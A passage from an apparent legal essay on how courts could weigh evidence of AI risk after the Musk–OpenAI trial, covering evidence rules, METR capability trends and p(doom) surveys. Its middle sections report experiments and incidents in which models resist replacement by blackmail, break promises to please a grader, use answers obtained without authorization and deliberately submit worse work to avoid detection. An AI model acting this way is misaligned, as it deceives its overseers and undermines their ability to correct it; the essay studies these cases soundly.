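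Ortutay and O'Brien put Russell's fee at $5,000 an hour. AIChief's *We now have a very boring expert witness testifying to AI risks*, which repeats a post from The Verge, gives it as $4,000 an hour for the first 40 hours and $1,500 an hour after that. The accounts could both be true if Russell charged more for his time in court, as some experts do, but neither mentions a separate court rate. The Verge's reporter thought the testimony was an expensive way to use up time and did not see how it was relevant to the dispute. Some jurors may have felt the same, but one reporter's reaction is poor evidence of what they thought.

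### Predictions from Musk and Brockman

Musk was the first witness. On April 28 his lawyer, Steven Molo, asked for his views on AI, and Musk said he expected it to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He compared AI to a "very smart child" whom nobody can control once it grows up, although its parents can instill good values first. No reporter attributed a comparably bold prediction to Russell. Yet Russell's opinions had to survive a challenge before trial, and six days after Musk's prediction, the judge cut Russell off for speculating about jobs.

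Brockman, a defendant, testified that we are 80 percent of the way to AGI (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). He explained that today's models are smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". It's hard to know what he was measuring, and the last 20 percent could take one year or thirty.

The witnesses seem to have meant different things by AGI. Musk described it as AI that is "as smart as any human". A 2019 contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which became public as a trial exhibit, defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Lopatto and Field (2026). A machine that can answer any question but can't carry out a project alone might meet Musk's definition but not the contract's. The jurors had no way to compare "next year" with "80 percent", and nobody was required to give them one. An opposing lawyer would normally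 have pressed an expert on such definitions at a deposition.

Rule 701 limits the opinions a witness may give without qualifying as an expert. The opinion must be rationally based on what the witness perceived, and it must help jurors understand the testimony or decide a disputed fact. It cannot rest on the scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge that Rule 702 covers. The advisory committee added that last condition in 2000 to stop lawyers from avoiding the tests for experts by presenting "an expert in lay witness clothing".

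A prediction can satisfy Rule 701. According to the committee's note, most courts let a business's owner or officer testify to its projected profits because that person knows the business from running it. Brockman could partly rely on this reasoning when he described his own company's progress, though the goal he measured it against was not an everyday one. Musk's prediction was about AI in general, and it seems hard to reach without specialized knowledge.

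A better justification is that Musk was describing his own beliefs. He claimed to have founded and funded OpenAI because he feared what AI might become, so his views were relevant. But his 2026 prediction about the following year is weak evidence of why he gave money in 2015. If OpenAI had objected, the judge would have had good grounds to exclude the prediction. No objection appears in the accounts, and OpenAI may not have wanted to make one. Axios observed that OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, did not attack Musk's concerns about AGI. He argued instead that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from it as anyone at OpenAI.

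### Fear as evidence of motive

Evidence of what the founders feared in 2015 was much easier to admit, because the hearsay rule does not bar a statement offered for a purpose other than proving that it is true. Musk told the jurors that OpenAI essentially came about because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above AI's. Musk's lawyers needed the jurors to believe that the conversation had alarmed Musk and led him to act, not that Page's insult was accurate.

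When someone writes directly about their own fear, Rule 803(3) provides a hearsay exception. It covers statements of a person's state of mind at the time, including motive, intent and plan, but not statements of belief offered to prove the fact believed. Suppose one of the founders had written in a 2015 email, "I am afraid that AGI will escape our control." The email could help prove that the founder was afraid, and so why he wanted a charity, but not that AGI will escape anyone's control. If a party asks, the judge must tell the jurors to use the evidence only for its permitted purpose.

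The opponent can still dispute whether the fear was real. Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety. More damagingly, Brockman recalled that when Musk resigned from OpenAI in 2018, Musk told the staff he would pursue AGI at Tesla and concentrate on catching up with DeepMind rather than work on safety. The staff reacted badly. If Brockman was right, Musk had given in to the pressure that Russell described to the jury eight years later.

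Evidence of Musk's motives is hard to separate from predictions about AI. Ortutay and O'Brien wrote that Musk skirted the judge's guidance against exploring AI's dangers, though much of what he said was also evidence of his motives. On April 30, a few hours after Gonzalez Rogers excluded "issues of catastrophe or extinction", Molo asked Musk to clarify an old remark about a robot army. Musk said that robots had to be safe to avoid "a Terminator situation". The judge then asked him for a one-sentence summary of *The Terminator*, and he replied in front of the jury that in the worst case "AI kills us all". This was a description of a film and clearly not expert evidence. Still, the jurors heard about extinction from Musk, who had no duty to explain his method, rather than from the computer scientist who could have told them how seriously to take the risk.

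### A party's own words

OpenAI's lawyers used Musk's old posts and emails freely. They could do so because, under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opponent offers it against that party. The statement can be an opinion, and it doesn't have to rest on first-hand knowledge or a reliable method, or have been against the party's interests when it was made. Parties don't need to cross-examine themselves, and they can take the stand to explain what they meant.

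Savitt showed Musk's post predicting that Tesla would help to build AGI, and another saying that the future would be "amazing" with AI and robots. Musk replied that there were many possible futures, some good and some not, and that it was generally better to err towards optimism. Jurors also saw predictions they could check. In January 2018 Musk had written that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and Brockman remembered him giving it a "zero percent chance". By the time of the trial OpenAI was worth around $852 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), which gave jurors a fair reason to discount Musk's forecast for next year.

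The rule also covers statements by a party's employees about matters within their jobs, but only if they make them while still employed. This limit matters for AI companies because people who worry about safety often speak up after they leave. Musk wanted to use a series of social media posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Gonzalez Rogers, of the Northern District of California, ruled in Pretrial Order No. 2 that the posts were hearsay.

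Musk's lawyers argued that they wanted the posts for another purpose, to show that he had no reason to discover earlier that OpenAI was turning commercial. The judge answered that this contradicted Musk's own previous account, in which he said that by 2023 he had concluded OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and had hired lawyers to investigate. The posts came later, so they could not explain his delay.

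The jury could still have heard the former executive's criticisms if Musk's lawyers had deposed him or called him to testify. He would then have answered questions about them under oath, as former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did about their *Economist* article.

### Charters, system cards and risk frameworks

A court could admit an AI company's official documents on similar grounds, and a charter is the simplest case. Musk argued that OpenAI had made commitments and broken them. Words that create a commitment, like those in a contract, are not hearsay when a lawyer offers them to show what someone promised, because their relevance doesn't depend on whether they are true. Altman's 2015 message proposing a nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely could be admitted on this basis, and it was also an opposing party's statement.

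A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. If a card reports that the model deceived its testers, and someone later sues the developer over a deception, the plaintiff could offer that passage as the developer's own statement. The developer could not use the rule that allows this to offer the card's reassuring passages on its own behalf. However, Rule 106 lets the developer insist that jurors also see any other part of the card that they ought in fairness to consider at the same time and, since December 2023, even if that part is hearsay.

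In risk frameworks, developers describe dangerous abilities that future models might have and the safeguards each would require. These may be the most useful of these documents in a case about AGI, since they show that the company had foreseen a danger and decided how to respond. Musk's lawyers could not get the extinction probabilities that Russell took from others admitted. But if a company had published a probability in its own framework, a plaintiff could offer it against that company without any expert. The judge would still have to consider Rule 403, and the company could explain that it was planning for a remote possibility, since listing a danger in a framework doesn't prove that the danger is likely.

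Outside evaluators' reports are harder to admit, because an evaluator's statement doesn't count as the company's own unless the company adopted it or authorized the evaluator to speak for it. Gonzalez Rogers excluded a letter from Delaware's attorney general and a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, noting that nobody from either office would testify and that Musk could not cross-examine them. A party with a favorable safety evaluation would be wise to have the person who carried it out testify.

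The trial in Oakland barely tested any of this. Savitt asked Musk whether he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk smiled and asked why it would be a card. On April 29, the judge ruled that the lawyers could not go into the safety details of any specific product, which kept out the failures of both ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot Grok.

### The verdict

The nine jurors deliberated for just under two hours on the morning of May 18 and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they got no further than the first question on the verdict form. The time limit for the charitable trust claim was three years, and Musk had filed in August 2024.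 He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted its verdict, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims.

The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Their verdict depended on when Musk learned of the alleged breach, which had nothing to do with Russell's testimony, so we can infer almost nothing from it about what they thought of him. A juror could have found him convincing and still voted the same way. At most, the verdict suggests that the jurors weren't swayed by fear of AI, since frightened jurors might have looked for a way around the deadline, though the judge had excluded the testimony most likely to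 frighten them.

The jurors' questions are slightly better evidence. Law360 reported that they asked about AI safety during the trial and that Gonzalez Rogers refused to let the lawyers respond. At least some jurors wanted to know more about the subject than she thought the case required.

Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The limits on Russell's testimony would be a poor ground for that appeal. An appeals court overturns a judgment for a mistake about evidence only if the mistake affected a party's substantial rights, and testimony about extinction could hardly have changed the jurors' view of when Musk should have sued. If the Ninth Circuit revived the claims for some other reason, a second jury might have to decide whether OpenAI broke its promises, and the lawyers could argue again about what Russell may say.

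## What evidence can there be about an AI system that does not yet exist?

An expert who testifies about a future AI system has to reason from something that already exists. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe largely because it relied on other people's probability estimates, so no one in the Oakland case had to work out what he could have used instead. He could have drawn on measurements of how fast AI is improving, experiments on present models, records of AI agents misbehaving, or theoretical arguments about goals and incentives.

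### Trends in capability

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The hours measure how hard the task is, not how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

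METR pays professionals, mostly software engineers, to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the model on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months.

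An expert could extend this trend with simple arithmetic. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, which over 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months. This is slower than METR's rate, probably because it uses only the first and last measurements, which came from different tasks, while METR fits a line through many models. The forecast for m months ahead is 27 hours multiplied by 2^(m/d), where d is the doubling time in months.

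| Doubling time | Forecast after one year | Forecast after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 rate) | about 270 hours | about 2,700 hours |
| 4.2 months (first and last measurements only) | about 195 hours | about 1,400 hours |
| 7 months (METR's original rate for 2019 to 2025) | about 90 hours | about 290 hours |

The one-year forecasts range from just over two 40-hour weeks of work to nearly seven. The highest forecast is three times the lowest after one year and more than nine times the lowest after two, so an expert can defend a short-range forecast much more easily than a long-range one.

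This kind of evidence does fairly well on the *Daubert* questions. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can repeat the analysis, and several have. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reanalyzes results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It does not challenge the exponential growth, but it finds that the same increase on METR's scale doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

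METR can also put error bars on its measurements. It estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, at 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106. The doubling time since then is 3.5 months if the true starting point was 32 minutes, and 5.1 months if it was 106. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An expert can therefore testify more confidently about the speed of the trend than about any particular time horizon.

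The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, although the models were mostly the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

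All of these errors concern the measurement. So far there is little evidence by which to judge the error rate of the forecast. Someone who had applied METR's seven-month doubling time in March 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026. The measured figure was almost four times that. One miss doesn't establish an error rate, and the tasks had changed in the meantime, but an opposing lawyer would certainly ask about it.

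METR's researchers presented the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed conference, in 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", but the article itself is critical, which suggests that the field is far from agreeing. Many researchers accept that METR has measured something real, but far fewer would accept every forecast based on it.

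The inference is weaker when an expert moves from METR's tasks to work in general, because the tasks are mostly in software and a computer can usually check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can use automatic checking in training, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. METR added some tasks that require judgment to its November report. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

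The gap between how AI models perform on test tasks and how they perform at real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do the work that employees give them. At an 80 percent success rate, it calculated time horizons based on METR's chart that were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These multiples are rough because Naam, an author and investor, derived the METR side of the comparison indirectly from another index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by testing six models on real tasks from Hong's employer, Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff.

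The forecasts in the table also reach task lengths at which hours may stop being a meaningful unit. Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that one person has to debug a program in a single sitting, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up, so a forecast of 195 hours could greatly understate what the system can do.

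None of these numbers shows whether a system would be dangerous. A model with a 200-hour horizon could do the equivalent of five weeks' work attacking a hospital's network or securing it. Which it does depends on how it tends to behave, who is using it, what it can access and what safeguards are in place. A trend can show that a system will soon be able to cause a certain kind of harm, which is useful in court if the defendant argues that the harm is impossible. An expert needs other evidence to say that the harm is likely.

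### Experiments on present models

Researchers study what models tend to do by placing them in situations where good and bad conduct lead to different actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, is a strong example. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model could learn from this to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both usually lead to the same behavior, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

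To separate them, the researchers took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers did not just state the preferences in the model's instructions, because a capable model might disbelieve them or realize it was being tested.

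Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late copy broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. The early copy did so 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The grader's supposed preference therefore made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late in training. The model also sided increasingly with the grader in 14 other coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied.

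The researchers expect future models to do this more, because developers are greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning and models are getting better at recognizing the situation they are in. The rise during o3's training supports this prediction, because the behavior grew along with one of its suspected causes. But the researchers are extrapolating from one model's training to models that other people will train with other methods, perhaps after reading the paper.

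Such an experiment is therefore much better evidence that models can do this than that future models will. One properly documented case is enough to show that something is possible. A rate such as 87 percent applies to the situation the researchers built, and a different promise or task would have produced a different rate. These copies of o3 also lacked the safety training that the public version had gone through.

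Experiments on self-preservation have the same limitation. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave its Claude Opus 4 model control of email at a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In 96 percent of runs, the model tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, they asked the model to consider whether the situation was real, and it tried blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real than when it concluded that it was in a test. This makes the danger harder to dismiss, but it also means that tests may overstate or understate how dangerous a model would be outside them.

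The expert would have to connect the experiment to the case, as the experts in *Joiner* had to do with the infant mice. Here, that means explaining how invented documents or a cornered email agent resemble the circumstances in which a future system will work. Højmark and colleagues make this easier than most researchers do, because they compared an early and a late copy and gave reasons for expecting the difference to grow.

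Of the four kinds of evidence, experiments do best on testing, because a second team can repeat them. Outsiders would need OpenAI's private copies of o3 to repeat the main result here, but they could repeat a related one on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. In a version of that model that other people had trained to cheat on tests, the grader's influence on behavior was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The paper gives error bars for its rates, based on about 300 runs each, but nobody has an error rate for predicting a later model's conduct from an earlier model's. The method is only months old, so an expert could not yet call it generally accepted, which would matter most in the state courts that still follow *Frye*.

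### Records of real incidents

Incident records are not open to the objection that researchers invented the situation to get the result. Anthropic published one in the system card for Mythos, the model Russell mentioned in testimony that Gonzalez Rogers struck. Højmark and colleagues recount that a model obtained the correct answers to a problem without authorization, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

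This is valuable evidence for an expert on loss of control, because the model broke a rule and concealed it, and its recorded reasoning shows the motive. The expert could argue that a more capable system with the same tendency would conceal its actions better, so developers would catch it less often.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many times similar models did similar work without cheating. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day. If they misbehave once in a thousand tasks, the company has a thousand incidents a day, and if they misbehave once in ten million, it has one every ten days. A published description of a single incident is consistent with both rates. Airlines and hospitals also learn from incident reports, but they can usually count flights and patients.

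Comparing developers by their incident records would be even worse, because a company that monitors its agents closely and publishes what it finds will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't monitor them. The records will also omit any incidents that agents successfully concealed, which matter most for a forecast about more capable systems.

Lawyers would argue about similarity too. In product liability cases, courts generally admit other accidents as proof of a danger only if they happened in substantially similar circumstances. OpenAI's own infrastructure was breached on July 19, 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym, and *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's short report on the breach. If the evaluations required agents to exploit security weaknesses, as the name suggests, OpenAI could say that the breach reveals little about agents doing ordinary office work.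 The plaintiff could answer that an agent that attacks the wrong target is dangerous whatever its instructions were. Both arguments are reasonable, and the outcome would depend on the harm alleged.

The *Daubert* questions apply to what an expert infers from an incident, not to the incident itself. An expert hardly needs a method to infer that something that has happened can happen again. But an estimate of how often it will happen in later systems has no known error rate, and it can't have one until developers publish how much their agents do as well as what goes wrong. Getting the incident report before the jury is easier, since in a case against the developer that wrote it, the report is the developer's own statement. In a case against a different company, an expert could probably still rely on the report under Rule 703, because AI safety researchers use such reports in their own work.

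### Arguments about goals and incentives

Of the four kinds of evidence, only theory applies directly to systems nobody has built. The oldest theoretical argument, which Russell has long made, is that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal afterwards. He usually gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee.

Højmark and colleagues accompany their experiment with a newer argument, more closely tied to how developers train models. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims only for the grader's approval will act identically, and get identical scores, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Training changes a model according to its scores, so it can't remove the second model's goal. The difference appears only when the grader is absent or mistaken, or can no longer affect anything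 the model aims for. Developers would then have the least control when they most needed it, and good results in earlier safety tests would not have warned them.

The logic is sound, but it shows only that training would fail to eliminate a model that seeks approval. Whether training produces such a model in the first place depends on what models learn most easily, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. The coffee argument has a similar gap. It assumes that a future system will pursue a goal consistently enough for the reasoning to apply, and present models often aren't that consistent.

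A judge would probably find theory the hardest of the four to admit by itself. An argument has no error rate, and these arguments are not yet generally accepted because AI researchers disagree sharply about them. Nguyen and Fithian mention two prominent essays that show the range of opinion, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. A theory better meets the testing criterion if it leads to a checkable prediction. The argument about graders predicts that more reinforcement learning will make models more sensitive to what they think the grader wants, and this happened with o3 on some tasks.

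An expert should probably present theory and experiment together, using the theory to explain why an observed trend would continue. Under *Joiner*, however, a judge may examine each study separately and find each one insufficient. Justice Stevens disagreed with this part of the decision because he saw nothing unscientific in experienced people weighing all the available evidence together. His view seems right for AGI, where no single study could be enough, but an expert who relies on it still has to explain how the evidence fits together.

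### How engineers and regulators use such evidence

Supporters of this testimony can reply that people routinely make serious decisions on similar evidence. Engineers calculate whether a new bridge will stand before anyone builds it. Drug regulators use animal and laboratory tests to decide whether a company may begin testing a compound in people. If courts refused to hear any expert who reasons from present evidence to a future danger, they would be rejecting ordinary professional practice.

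AI developers also rely on evaluations of existing models. Anthropic gave METR access to Claude Mythos 5.2 before releasing it and published METR's summary in the model's system card. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above an earlier one on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In *Kumho Tire*, the Supreme Court asked experts to be as rigorous in court as in their normal work, and these evaluations are the field's normal work. A developer that cites them when releasing a model would also find it awkward to call them unscientific when a plaintiff's expert relies on them.

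The reply is good but has limits. Bridge engineers rely on physics that has held for every bridge so far, and AI researchers have nothing comparable. METR was evaluating a model that existed, which is easier than predicting one that doesn't. A regulator can also refuse permission simply because a company hasn't shown that its product is safe, whereas in most civil cases the plaintiff has to prove the claim. Evidence that justifies caution may therefore be too weak to win a lawsuit. These limits affect how much the evidence proves, but they don't mean that a jury should never hear it.

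### Evidence that goes out of date before trial

All of this evidence ages quickly, and trials are slow. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, experts must normally hand over their written reports at least 90 days before trial, and judges often set a much earlier date. At the current rate estimated by METR, AI time horizons grow by almost 80 percent in 90 days, and more than fivefold in the nine months before trial if an expert finishes a report that early.

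Rule 26 also requires the side that called an expert to correct the expert's report if it is incomplete or incorrect in some important respect, usually no later than 30 days before trial. For example, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 14.5 hours in early 2026. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, and the figure is now about 12 hours. An expert who had relied on the first number in a pending case should have told the other side.

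The duty to supplement an expert report is harder to apply to new models. Courts treat it as a way to fix errors and fill gaps, and they often refuse to let a party use it to strengthen an expert's case. A report that said no AI could do a certain task would need correcting if a new model then did it. But if the report only described the models of its day, the new model doesn't make it wrong, and a judge might see an added section as a late new opinion. Russell's reference to Mythos may have failed for this reason. The rule has a fair purpose, since a lawyer can't prepare to question an expert about something that appeared last week, but it means jurors may hear about AI systems that people have stopped using.

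Evaluators' findings can also take time to become public. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, and they became public on November 9. Four days earlier, METR had published a fuller assessment of Anthropic, based on much more internal information.

Forecasts can change even faster than models. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave even odds that an AI company would be able to replace all its human researchers with AI before 2029. On November 10, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that everyone in the group, including Kokotajlo, now expected this in 2027. They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. If one of them had signed an expert report in August for a trial in November, the defense could have read the new forecast aloud on cross-examination.

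An expert who updates quickly isn't always more accurate. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40 hours. By March 5, after one impressive new model, she thought this was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which would grow to only about 35 by the end of December at METR's stated rate. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison is imperfect, but so far her January forecast looks better than her March guess.

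## How reliable are experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe?

A lawyer asked Stuart Russell at his deposition on December 2, 2025, whether there was any scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from AGI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that Russell called this "the right question", but the answers it quotes contain no estimate of his own. He said a percentage was "very difficult", partly because nobody understands how AI systems work, and that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from. For example, the economist Daron Acemoglu had talked of 25 percent, and Russell knew of no basis for this figure except Acemoglu's best guess.

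These answers help explain whose figures the lawyers were arguing about in March 2026. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer said then that Russell had determined a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years. If Russell had calculated that range himself, he would presumably have said so when a lawyer asked him for exactly that under oath. He had more likely taken it from others, and the judge excluded the probabilities he took from others.

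The range sounds small because it is annual. If the risk is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, which leaves a risk of 9.6 percent over the decade. At 3 percent a year, the chance of surviving is 0.97^10, or about 0.737, and the risk is 26.3 percent. Simply adding up the years would give 30 percent, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. Conversely, a 25 percent risk spread evenly over 25 years is about 1.1 percent a year, so two estimates that sound far apart may agree. These calculations assume that the risk is the same every year, but most people who worry about AGI expect it to depend on what developers have built by then.

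Russell did offer one number at the deposition, saying that the risk people would accept as reasonable was nearer 1 in 100 million a year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. A risk of 1 percent a year is a million times higher. The comparison is a clever way to argue without a precise estimate, because even if the experts he mentioned had exaggerated the danger ten-thousandfold, the real risk would still be a hundred times the acceptable level. But the argument works only if their estimates have some basis. It also puts the burden of proof on developers, which a civil court normally would not do, and it depends on a judgment about how much risk people should accept, which is not a question about computer science.

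Individual estimates have become more common and more extreme since the deposition. In September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew over 110 million views and started a public argument about "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of these estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 percent but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

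Williams's 70 percent figure depends heavily on the condition that there is no regulation. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation, and that regulation would cut the risk to 10 percent, his overall estimate would be 40 percent. A lawyer who read the 70 percent figure to a jury without its condition would be misquoting him.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids relying on a few outspoken people. The most cited is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote that results from a 2024 survey should be out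 soon, but researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison in 2026.

Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, whose wording appears in an earlier version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the third asked about that outcome within the next 100 years. All three include disempowerment, so none of the answers is strictly a probability of extinction. A researcher who expected everyone to survive under the permanent rule of machines should have counted that too.

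The median answer to the broadest question was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because some researchers gave very high probabilities. Both figures are correct, so each side's lawyer could cite the one that suited them. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

The wording had a much greater effect when the researchers predicted dates. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2047. When they asked others about every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The questions came with somewhat different instructions, but Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. When they named a year and asked for a probability,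 the median wait for machines that could do every task was 34 years, but it was 17 years when they named a probability and asked for a year. If researchers' answers about their own technology change this much with the wording, their answers about human extinction probably deserve even less confidence.

Another difficulty is that many people don't answer surveys. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. In an earlier survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to work in universities and their work was cited somewhat less, but the investigators saw no worrying bias. These checks help, but they can only compare known traits, such as employer or publications, so nobody knows what the researchers who didn't respond think about extinction.

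The possible error is large when few people respond. About 10 percent of the 1,090 experts who received the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) completed it. Suppose 40 percent of respondents to a survey with that response rate think the risk is serious. The true share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 4 percent, if all the nonrespondents disagree, to 94 percent, if they all agree. It is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the survey alone can't show what it is.

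Survey estimates can depend heavily on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues had asked researchers. Their median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' median (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). The audience members had chosen to attend, not all of them were AI researchers, and the organizers had changed the question slightly. Two more years of progress in AI may also have made them more worried.

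Asking researchers what worries them most about AI also doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, 10 percent misuse, and 4 percent the alignment and control of AI. These results don't contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues, though Karanam presents them as a correction to the headlines about extinction. A researcher could think there is a 10 percent chance of extinction this century and still worry most about what criminals will do with AI next year.

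Some critics object to the people behind the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* linked it to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence and that critics say distracts from present harms. This would be a fair subject for cross-examination, but Grace and colleagues have published their questions, so anyone can check whether the questions are loaded. They also wrote that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, so an expert who told a jury that the survey measures the risk would be claiming more than they did.

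A more recent survey supports the view that concern is widespread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That is an opinion about policy, though, and someone could hold it for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Tournaments and expert panels

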